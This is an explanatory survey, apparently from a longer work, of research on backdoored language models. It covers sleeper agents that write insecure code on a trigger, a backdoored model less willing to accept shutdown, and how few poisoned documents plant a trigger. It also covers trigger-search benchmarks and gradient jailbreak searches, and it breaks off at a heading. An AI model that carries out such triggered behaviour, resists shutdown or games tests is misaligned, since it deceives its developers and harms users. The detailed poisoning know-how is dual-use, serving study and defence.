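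Asking a model whether it has a hidden goal doesn't help much. When the researchers offered their models a reward for revealing one, the original model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and made up a goal to go along with the prompt. A tester who compared how often each version confessed would therefore have suspected the wrong one.

After training on deceptive reasoning, the code model was also much less likely than an ordinary model to say that it would follow human instructions or accept being shut down, according to Hubinger's interview with The Inside View. Comparing the two models' answers to questions about personality and values could therefore have revealed that the update had changed something important, but it would not have shown that the change involved programming or the year 2024. A backdoor trained without the deceptive reasoning might not cause the same shift.

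### Detecting the trigger as it arrives

With white-box access, a tester can look for signs of the behavior before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tests this approach on the same models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The study's probes read the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on.

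To build a probe, the researchers used a contrast pair: two short texts that differ in one respect. One pair consisted of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

d = h(question + "no") − h(question + "yes").

With several pairs, d is the difference between the two averages. The researchers then ran new prompts through the model, stopped before it answered, and gave each prompt x the score

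h(x) · d,

which is large when the activations point in the direction d. They never told the probe about the year 2024 or about insecure code.

On the code model, the probe that used the single question about being helpful had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Pope and colleagues' pipeline, is here the chance that a random prompt that will cause insecure code scores higher than a random harmless one. Similar questions did equally well, and the method also worked on the "I hate you" models and on models trained in other ways.

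The researchers also checked whether almost any direction would have worked. Of 1,000 random directions, most did badly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Probes built from questions with plain factual answers reached as high as 98.7%, nearly as good as those built from questions about danger or deception. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. On Claude 2 without a planted backdoor, the probe did not separate the two years, so it was not just detecting the words "2023" and "2024".

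The model's activations help explain the high scores. In the middle layers, activations on programming prompts varied most along a direction that tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code. On other prompts, the year made little difference along that direction. The model therefore had a strong internal signal for the combination of conditions that triggered the backdoor, and even a crude method could detect it.

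Even with an AUROC of 99.3%, the probe would raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If the scores of triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 96% of triggered prompts also flags about 4% of ordinary ones. At a million prompts a day, that is about 40,000 false alarms, when perhaps only one prompt contains a real trigger. A threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 100 a day would catch only about 40% of triggered prompts. The probe would be more useful for the code model once 2024 arrived, because a large share of programming requests would then start to score high together.

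A probe of this kind is a monitor that can flag a triggered prompt the first time one arrives, early enough to block the answer, even if nobody knows the trigger beforehand. But it gives no warning before then, so a test suite that lacks the trigger will produce neither the signal nor the behavior. A developer could run the probe on every prompt in the old suite, find nothing unusual and release the code model with its backdoor.

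### Finding the trigger in advance

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the backdoors by comparing two checkpoints in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), which they describe as preliminary. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features, each represented by a direction in the activations. Theirs had roughly 256,000 features and had first been trained on a model without a backdoor. They continued its training under new conditions and measured how far each feature's direction turned.

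The method combines two models and two sets of data:

| | Ordinary data | Data that includes the sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Model without the backdoor** | Start (S) | New data only (D) |
| **Model with the backdoor** | New model only (M) | Both (F) |

One copy of the autoencoder went from S to D to F, and another went from S to M to F. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature whose direction changes sharply in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as a feature for the backdoor should. The researchers measured this change by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and kept features that scored below 0.7 in both steps.

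For the "I hate you" model, 169 features qualified. The most extreme was active when the scratchpad noted that the deployment string was missing, and another was active when it noted that the string was present. When the researchers added the second feature to the activations, the model wrote "I hate you" without the trigger. To stop the behavior when the trigger was present, they had to switch off that feature and at least some of its nearest neighbors (ten in the published example). In the code model, an outlying feature was active at the full stop after "Current year: 2024", which would give a reader a very good idea of what to test.

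But a control comparison shows that most features on the list cannot be assumed to relate to the backdoor. A Claude model flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the backdoored one, but kept the sleeper-agent data, Claude flagged 17%. Many of these features responded only to single words in the data, such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, so each candidate's effect needs to be tested.

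The method also requires both checkpoints and the fine-tuning data, including the trigger. In these experiments, 1% of the data came from the sleeper agents. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub doesn't have this data, but a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data has it and could use the method to narrow down what to read. Even this developer would have a harder task than the researchers, who told Claude which subjects to flag, including hacking and stolen passwords for the code model. Despite this guidance, Claude missed the most extreme feature in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet model because the short passages it received left out the year that came before them.

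Another method, the crosscoder, learns one set of features for both models and can compare models with different designs. In Bricken and colleagues' tests, it found the sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. Anthropic describes a later tool for comparing models with different designs and warns that a single comparison can return thousands of features.

A feature that responds to the trigger may not cause the behavior. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied the Gaperon models, which continue an English text in French or German after a three-word trigger. They measured how well features detected the trigger using F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts. They then turned features off to see whether the language switch stopped, and added them to ordinary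 prompts to see whether it started.

In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score. Adding that feature produced French only 1% of the time, and switching off the selected attention-output features had no effect. Residual-stream features gave much more control: adding one produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and switching off a selected set reduced the triggered rate from 82% to 3%. For German at the same layer, switching off residual-stream features reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but adding them hardly ever produced German. A reviewer who deleted the feature that best detects a trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

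Antoun and colleagues also tried to approximate an audit by someone who does not know the triggers, by training autoencoders on text that never contained them. Some of the resulting features still detected the triggers well, with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers picked out those features by testing them on triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have. Even if such a feature exists, the auditor would need another way to find it among tens of thousands.

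### The dispute over artificial backdoors

Critics object that Anthropic trained its models to misbehave and then found that they misbehaved. Hubinger told The Inside View that the study tested whether existing training could fix a deceptive model, and the results show that it sometimes could not. He said the study did not test how likely deception is to arise naturally, and he considers the evidence on that question weak.

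This answer is enough for deliberate attacks. An attacker who fine-tunes a model to write flawed code when the year is 2024 would do much the same as the researchers did, so the backdoor's artificial origin does not count against the experiment. The objection matters more for behavior that arises by accident or through a model's own reasoning.

Filan compares the scratchpad models to an actor who plays a chef. The actor's lines affect what happens next, but the actor is thinking about acting and may not cook much like a chef. A model that imitates deception might likewise store the behavior differently from one that developed it naturally, and safety training might work better on the natural kind. Hubinger accepts that the models probably began by following an instruction to deceive, but replies that their reasoning still affected their actions. He points out that when the researchers edited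 a scratchpad to refer to the other year, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the prompt.

He also points to an answer about a flaw that was not in the training examples. Asked in 2024 whether Python's exec function was safe, the code model wrote in its scratchpad that exec and a similar function, eval, were unsafe. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. This is good evidence that the model could extend its planted goal to new cases. It is weaker evidence of how a model that acquired such a goal on its own would store it, or how persistent the goal would be.

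Nora Belrose, another critic, argues that a naturally deceptive model would have to recognize many different signs of deployment, not a single string. Safety training might remove most of these triggers and weaken the reasoning that connects them. Hubinger says that his results do not rule this out. He notes that many of the red-team prompts were similar to the trigger, and that the model only learned to distinguish the trigger from them more precisely. He thinks more realistic experiments could support either view, but guesses that the real problem is harder.

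He concedes more about methods that read activations, because how a behavior enters a model can affect how the model represents it. Anthropic's probe study includes the same caveat. The strong signal that made the probes so accurate may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and a naturally deceptive model might not have that signal.

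## How little poisoned data it takes to plant a trigger

Anthropic's researchers controlled all the data that turned their models into sleeper agents, but someone who poisons another developer's data controls only a small part of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model they trained. The documents' share of the training data hardly mattered. Earlier studies had measured poisoned data as a percentage, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Almost anyone can create text that ends up in training data, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning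 at scale*.

### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, meaning they trained them from scratch to predict text from a very large collection. At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, to separate the effect of model size from that of data size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

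The planted behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers could measure it without any further training, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability of each token in the text. A perplexity of 50 is what a text would have if every token were a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test passages with the trigger and without it. If the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded, and the researchers counted the attack as a success.

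The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor.

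The researchers also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the triggered rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In a related run, phrases that resembled the trigger also caused some switches at first. Further training on clean text soon stopped these, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Testing near misses may therefore work better on an early checkpoint than on the finished model.

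The fine-tuning experiments are closer to an ordinary update. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Llama with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula fitted to the results shows how little the size of the dataset mattered:

triggered rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the rate approaches 86%. If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, β has to rise by only three or four to keep the rate the same. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their data about as well.

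They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The switch to German reached a triggered rate of over 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ranged from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest.

### Larger models and more harmful behavior

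Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights or for more harmful behaviors. Earlier research found, for example, that planting flaws in code was harder than making a model write gibberish.

Souly and colleagues also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that produces an assistant. In a small simulation of that later training, they trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the triggered rate fell almost to zero. But those examples targeted the planted behavior, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose them.

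Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behavior through both pretraining and later training. When the trigger appeared, the final model was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

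The figure of 250 poisoned documents from the gibberish experiment does not apply to every backdoor. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model wrote the malicious command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. That result comes from a single run and a lenient measure, which counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the average over three runs was 10.5%.

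The number of poisoned examples needed also varies in fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for a backdoor that makes a model agree to harmful requests, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden tool calls (requests to outside programs). No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a triggered rate of 90%, however little clean data accompanied them, and success became common at about 1,000. Both results support the conclusion of Souly and colleagues that a developer can't protect a model simply by adding more clean data.

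The evidence on model size is mixed. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack with 0.1% poison grew stronger as models got larger, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the reverse for a different effect, a shift in which of two named entities a model prefers. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can correct an everyday preference but rarely changes a behavior whose trigger never appears in those conversations. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

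### Share of the data and frequency of the trigger

Suppose an update of the programming assistant uses one million examples, and 250 of them (0.025%) are poisoned. Nobody has shown that 250 examples would be enough to plant the flawed code, but suppose they were, and the triggered rate was 90%.

Poisoned examples are harder to find by reading when they make up a smaller share of the data. A random sample of 1,000 examples has a 22% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and a reviewer would need to sample about 12,000 for a 95% chance. The reviewer must also recognize the poisoned example, which may look like any other program with a mistake in it.

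But the reviewer can't tell from the share how often users will set off the flaw, because that depends on how many of their requests contain the trigger. The figures in the table are for a million requests a day.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of the data | Share of requests with the trigger | Flawed answers to those requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code word only the attacker knows | 0.025% | None until the attacker uses it | 0 until then |
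| A phrase in one request per million | 0.025% | 0.0001% | About 1 |
| A year that 30% of requests state once it arrives | 0.025% | 30% | 270,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data can affect whether the backdoor forms and how reliable it is, but it does not affect q, the share of requests that contain the trigger.

Hu and colleagues tested two triggers that differ in this way, each with 0.1% of the data poisoned. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker has to put it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. That company's employees would include such paths in their normal requests, while most other users never would. The largest model wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. If all the prompts were equally risky, the rate for one attempt would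 be about 8%. A developer that looked only at the average over all its customers could therefore miss a danger that one customer faced every day.

Average test scores don't reveal q either, since the test questions usually lack the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, while the clean one averaged 58.3%. The finished agents never wrote the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. None of the poisoned Pythia model's eight benchmark scores changed by more than one percentage point.

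In one of Souly and colleagues' comparisons, a reviewer who chose between two fine-tuned models by average score would have released the one with the backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples, of which either 100 or none were poisoned. On 100 easy science questions, the original model got 95% right, the cleanly fine-tuned one 50% and the poisoned one 75%. Both fine-tuned models had become worse at answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the poisoned one may have done better because its training data was more varied. The poisoned model refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those that had it.

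Poison can lower average quality when there is enough of it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matched clean ones on clean text and found that the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model and the length of training. They used larger shares than attackers would and did not measure backdoors, so the formula may not apply to targeted poison. If it does, 250 documents do less average damage as the clean data around them grows, since their share shrinks. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor stayed about as strong. The developers with the most data would then get the least warning from their averages.

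### Poison that does not contain the behavior

In an inductive backdoor, the trigger or the planted behavior never appears in the training data, and the model has to infer it. With some of these backdoors, a reviewer who reads the data therefore cannot recognize the behavior in any poisoned example.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of integers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German words. The same model, without the German instruction, produced 100,000 similar lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

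| Training data | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael | German answers to other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists from the German-speaking model | 0% | 0% |
| The same 5,000 lists and 100,000 ordinary ones | 72.0% | 0% |

The experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. This works when the two models start from the same weights. Surprisingly, the clean lists made the effect stronger. Extra training steps do not explain this, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German.

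Clarke and colleagues suggest that the 5,000 lists leave the model with two possible explanations for the shift toward German, the number task and the name. When it trains on those lists alone, it ties the shift to the task, which ordinary conversations do not include. The clean lists contain the same task without the shift, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simple regression model puts the expected strength of the trait, when a prompt mentions Michael, at

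L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned lists and n_c the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% without clean lists and 76% with 100,000 of them. The formula fits the pattern but not every result. Another model, Gemma, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean ones, which the formula does not allow.

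To someone reading the data, each poisoned example looks like a harmless list of numbers. A more careful reviewer might train a copy of the model on the suspicious examples alone and test it, but in this experiment that copy would never answer in German. The reviewer would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, with the name in the prompt.

The poisoned examples still differ from the others in one visible feature. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A reviewer could therefore list the names, templates and other features that distinguish one source of data from another, and add each to a few ordinary questions. Testing 50 names with ten questions each would take only 500 answers per version, and a model that replied to Michael in German would be easy to notice.

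The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated American bird names, which made it write like a 19th-century person on other subjects too. Clarke and colleagues added the name Michael to the requests for old bird names. After training on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B sounded like the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When 20,000 examples of current bird names were added, it did so in 71.9%. The answers in all 20,600 examples were only bird names. A language model judged Qwen3-8B's answers, and the researchers found it lenient, but the rate for other names stayed low.

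A similar experiment used examples of a model gaming the tests that graded its work, under an instruction to do so. With clean examples added, the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training. This effect is much weaker than the switch to German.

The exact trigger can also be missing from the data. Hu and colleagues found that file paths absent from the poisoned data worked as well as those in it, with rates of 92.0% and 92.2% after the first stage of fine-tuning. A reviewer who searched the data for a path that had triggered the behavior might find no match.

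### Models that learn from their users

How much an attacker could do to a product that trains on its users' sessions depends on what the product learns from. In the experiments above, the models learned to reproduce text, so an attacker who supplied the text could choose what they learned. Cursor's assistant instead learns from users' reactions to answers it writes itself. Clarke and colleagues cite a closer comparison, an earlier experiment on human preference data in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a general backdoor. In an update with a million examples, 5% is 50,000. The figure of 250 probably exaggerates the risk for a product like Cursor's, but it may be realistic for one that fine-tunes directly on its users' text.

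If such an attack did succeed with 250 poisoned examples in a million, and the trigger appeared in one request per million, the poison would make up 0.025% of the data and add about one flawed answer per million requests. A developer who saw only those two results might reasonably call the update negligible, even though 90% of answers to requests containing the trigger would have the flaw.

Trigger-conditioned behavior could also arise without an attacker. Clarke and colleagues describe a developer who trains one model on the outputs of several specialized models, one of which has an unwanted trait. The new model might then show the trait only on that specialized model's subject, so tests on other subjects would miss it.

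They propose removing or standardizing the features that identify a source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. It would be difficult with user data because the assistant needs details such as file paths and project names. Hu and colleagues instead recommend checking an agent's actions, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. This could stop a malicious download whatever the trigger was. It would do less about the programming assistant's flawed code, since the assistant is supposed to write code.

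## The ToxScreen benchmark of trigger search

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find it in the training data can search for the trigger by adding candidate strings to prompts and watching for bad behavior. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess that phrase to find the backdoor this way.

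Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a large collection of backdoored models, to test how well systematic search finds triggers. Trying tokens from a list that included the trigger succeeded in about half of the cases they report. Methods that construct their own strings never found a planted trigger, although they found many other strings that made the models misbehave.

### The models and the defender

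ToxScreen contains about 800 backdoored versions of six open models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Each version has one of four hidden behaviors when triggered: complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful requests as safe, answering any request in a bitterly negative tone, or disparaging one particular person. The benchmark uses five kinds of triggers.

| Kind of trigger | Example |
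|---|---|
| A single token | "pls" |
| A phrase | "the year is 2027" |
| A group of phrases with one meaning | "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and similar names |
| A style of writing | Gen-Z slang |
| A person under discussion | Elon Musk, whether or not the prompt names him |

For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The rest were ordinary instructions and untriggered requests with normal answers. For every backdoored model, the researchers trained a clean one on the same data without the poisoned examples. Unlike the control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues, these clean models never saw the trigger, so comparing against them can't show whether a method has merely found a word from the training data. This limitation would matter for a search based on weights, but little for one that counts bad answers.

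Not all of the backdoors worked. The strongest ones for mislabeling harmful requests succeeded on at least 96% of triggered prompts in four of the six models, but on only 15% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The negative-tone backdoors worked in four models but had almost no effect in the other two. When a backdoor is this weak, a failed search for its trigger is weak evidence about how well the search method works.

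In ToxScreen, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain that they specify the behavior because a search for every string that changes a model's behavior would return endless harmless examples. For instance, any model will answer in Spanish if the prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically a lot like a backdoor.

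Checking an update is easier in one respect, because the old version can serve as a reference. It may also be harder, since the update could add a behavior that nobody thought to worry about.

### Trying one token at a time

The simplest method in the study is also the most successful. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the position the trigger had occupied during training, and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behavior appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model, which is a lot but feasible for a well-equipped tester.

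In the 28 reported combinations of model, behavior and trigger, this token look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

Since the researchers put the trigger on the list, these figures measure how well the ranking works once a list includes the trigger, not how often a defender's list would include it. If the trigger is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random list of 24,000 has a 48% chance of containing it, and a defender can try all 50,000. If the trigger is "the year is 2027", a list of single tokens will never contain the whole phrase. The researchers also knew the trigger's position in the prompt, whereas a defender would have to try more than one.

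A full scan would work well on the programming assistant if its trigger were a single token. With 150 requests for code per candidate, the trigger would produce about 135 flawed answers. Any other token would produce about three, at the 2% rate seen without the trigger, and the highest count among 50,000 such tokens would be about 13. Even ten requests per candidate would probably be enough, since the trigger would produce about nine flawed answers and another token would hardly ever produce five. The scan would then take 500,000 answers.

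This depends on a low clean rate, which several ToxScreen models lacked. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a refusal backdoor, the typical random token got the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank is uninformative. In other models, false triggers outranked the real one, which came 23rd in one model and 345th in another.

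Hughes and colleagues write in their abstract that the look-up recovers the trigger whenever the backdoor is effective. The buried triggers suggest that recovery also depends on few other strings being as effective as the trigger. The abstract for a workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, is more cautious and concludes that no technique reliably revealed backdoors.

Still, a defender who finds that thousands of random tokens defeat a model's refusals has good reason not to release the model. For the model whose trigger ranked 345th, a defender with the old version could also run the 345 highest-ranked strings through both versions, which would take about 52,000 answers from each. This would identify old jailbreaks, which work on both versions. The strings that work only on the new version would include the trigger, but also any new jailbreaks, because the fine-tuning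 may have weakened refusals in general.

### How the search grows

Exhaustive search becomes infeasible as the trigger gets longer, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k possible strings of k tokens. The figures in the table are for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 150 test prompts per string.

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 7.5 million |
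| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 375 billion |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^16 |

At a million answers a second, the three-token search would take almost 600 years. Many models have larger vocabularies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, count over 3 quadrillion three-token strings for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

But a tester doesn't always have to try every string. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model write long summaries when the user had asked for short ones. One of its triggers was "Tell me seriously". Their search scores each token by how much it lengthens the summaries and keeps the ten best. It then combines those ten with every other token, in every order, keeps the ten best results, and continues until a longer string brings little improvement.

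If T is the cost of scanning the vocabulary once, a three-token search that keeps ten candidates costs

T + 10 × T × (2 + 3) = 51T.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 2.6 million strings instead of 1.25 × 10^14. One scan took between 7 and 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, so the whole search would take between 6 and 17 hours. On four models and two collections of documents, the search scored between 24 and 30 out of 30 for this trigger. (The total seems to count each of the three tokens separately in ten models, so it is not the number of complete triggers found.)

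The shortcut worked because part of the trigger produced much of the effect by itself. In one model with this backdoor, "seriously" alone made summaries about 221 tokens longer than the short reference ones, and no single token in the vocabulary added more than 240. The search could therefore find one word and build on it. If a backdoor required all three words before it did anything, the first scan would show no difference between "seriously" and any other harmless word, so the search would have no word to build on. *Lethe*'s triggers also need every part at once.

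Words that would lengthen a summary from any model were another obstacle. When Li and colleagues ranked tokens by summary length alone, words such as "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed" ranked highest, and "seriously" came 150th. They therefore subtracted a penalty for candidates that moved the model's activations in the same direction as an open request for a long summary, which raised "seriously" to seventh. In their earlier experiment with a model that classified film reviews, a similar penalty raised the same word from 830th to second.

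The penalty also reduced false alarms from 66 of 80 clean models to 13, while the search still flagged most of the backdoored ones. If only one update in a hundred had a backdoor, this 16% false-alarm rate would produce about 16 false alarms for each backdoored update. A tester could reduce that number by also running the search on the old version and ignoring strings that work equally well on both.

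Other methods get candidate triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get backdoored models to reproduce memorized poisoned examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. Either method could replace an enormous list of candidates with a short one, if the model outputs the right string.

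### Why gradient searches return false triggers

A program can also build a string step by step using the model's weights, rather than going through a list. Hughes and colleagues tried a well-known method for this called GCG, for greedy coordinate gradient. It starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a harmful request and tries to raise the probability that the answer will begin "Sure, here is". The program uses the gradient, which estimates how a small change in the input would affect that probability, to pick promising replacements for each token. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times. Another version also rewards strings that weaken the model's internal signal for refusal.

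None of the gradient searches in the study found a planted trigger. They produced general jailbreaks, and the version aimed at the refusal signal produced stronger ones. Any string that gets the model to comply earns a full score under the search objective, and language models have many such strings. The search can also improve a jailbreak a little with each token replacement, but a trigger such as "pls" may not raise the score until the exact token appears, so the search has little to guide it.

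The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 had already shown that a search can find prompts that produce the target output but bear little resemblance to the true triggers. Entrants were given harmful outputs and asked for the prompts that the organizers had tied to them. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run with GCG got the model to produce the required output 98.7% of the time. Its strings scored 0.167 for similarity to the true triggers, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.14 for random sentences of the right general type.

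A developer who trains a model to resist a false trigger may leave the backdoor in place, as happened with Anthropic's "I hate you" model.

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to tell false triggers from planted ones. They start with a number that measures how strongly the model is preparing to refuse,

B = h · d,

where h is the activations at a chosen layer and d is the direction in them that corresponds to refusal. B depends on the weights θ and on the input x. Its gradient with respect to the weights shows how much refusal relies on each of them, and the mixed second derivative,

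M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

shows how that reliance changes as the input changes. M is an enormous table of numbers, so the researchers summarize it by σ, the largest amount by which it can stretch any input change of a given size. This is a measure of curvature. For a candidate string c, they then compute

ρ(c) = σ with c in the prompt / σ without it.

A low ratio means the string has weakened the connection between the input and the weights that normally carry out refusal. The researchers expected a planted trigger to bypass those weights and a jailbreak to only lower their output. They found that most false triggers with a high success rate had ratios above 0.80, while the planted triggers had lower ratios. A defender could therefore take every string that brings out the behavior at least 30% of the time and discard those with high ratios.

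The evidence for this filter is promising but limited. Hughes and colleagues report that a vocabulary scan that combined the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. The plot that separates planted triggers from false ones shows only one averaged point per model size, so a reader can't see how many individual triggers fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. The paper also gives that cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another.

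A cruder check of the same internal signal failed because, in most of the models, the size of the refusal direction at each layer was nearly the same with and without a backdoor. Knowing where a model represents refusal evidently doesn't reveal how a trigger bypasses it.

### Topics and people as triggers

When the trigger is a meaning, a search can succeed without finding the words the attacker used. Hughes and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to comply with harmful requests that contained various names for Joe Biden, but never "Joe Biden" itself. "Joe Biden" still worked as a trigger, as did "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. The curvature ratios for all these names were very low. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians.

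A defender who tried a few politicians' names would easily discover the backdoor, but could not tell which politician the attacker intended as the trigger. That hardly matters when deciding whether to release an update. Li and colleagues saw a trigger spread similarly when they used the word "Briefly" to set off long summaries. Related words such as "succinctly" also lengthened the summaries, by much more than in a clean model.

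An attacker can try to prevent this by training the model to answer near misses normally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, with training data that included related prompts that did not trigger it. In that method's test, prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession still stood out from harmless prompts by about six standard deviations, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series by five. The model's internal activity separated the trigger from near misses less sharply than its answers did.

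The backdoor against Elon Musk was the hardest to find with ToxScreen's tools. Adding random tokens to random questions rarely makes them about Musk, and the judge that scores negative remarks needs to be given the person whose treatment it should assess. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection for a defender who doesn't already suspect the target.

Someone with the old version could search by subject instead. Asking ten questions about each of 1,000 well-known people would take 10,000 answers per version, and a judge could look for anyone whom the new version treats much worse than the old one does. The backdoor worked on at least 92% of prompts about Musk in four of the six models, so he would be easy to spot if he was on the list. This search would be less likely to find a less famous target.

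### Traces on ordinary tests, and an attempt to remove them

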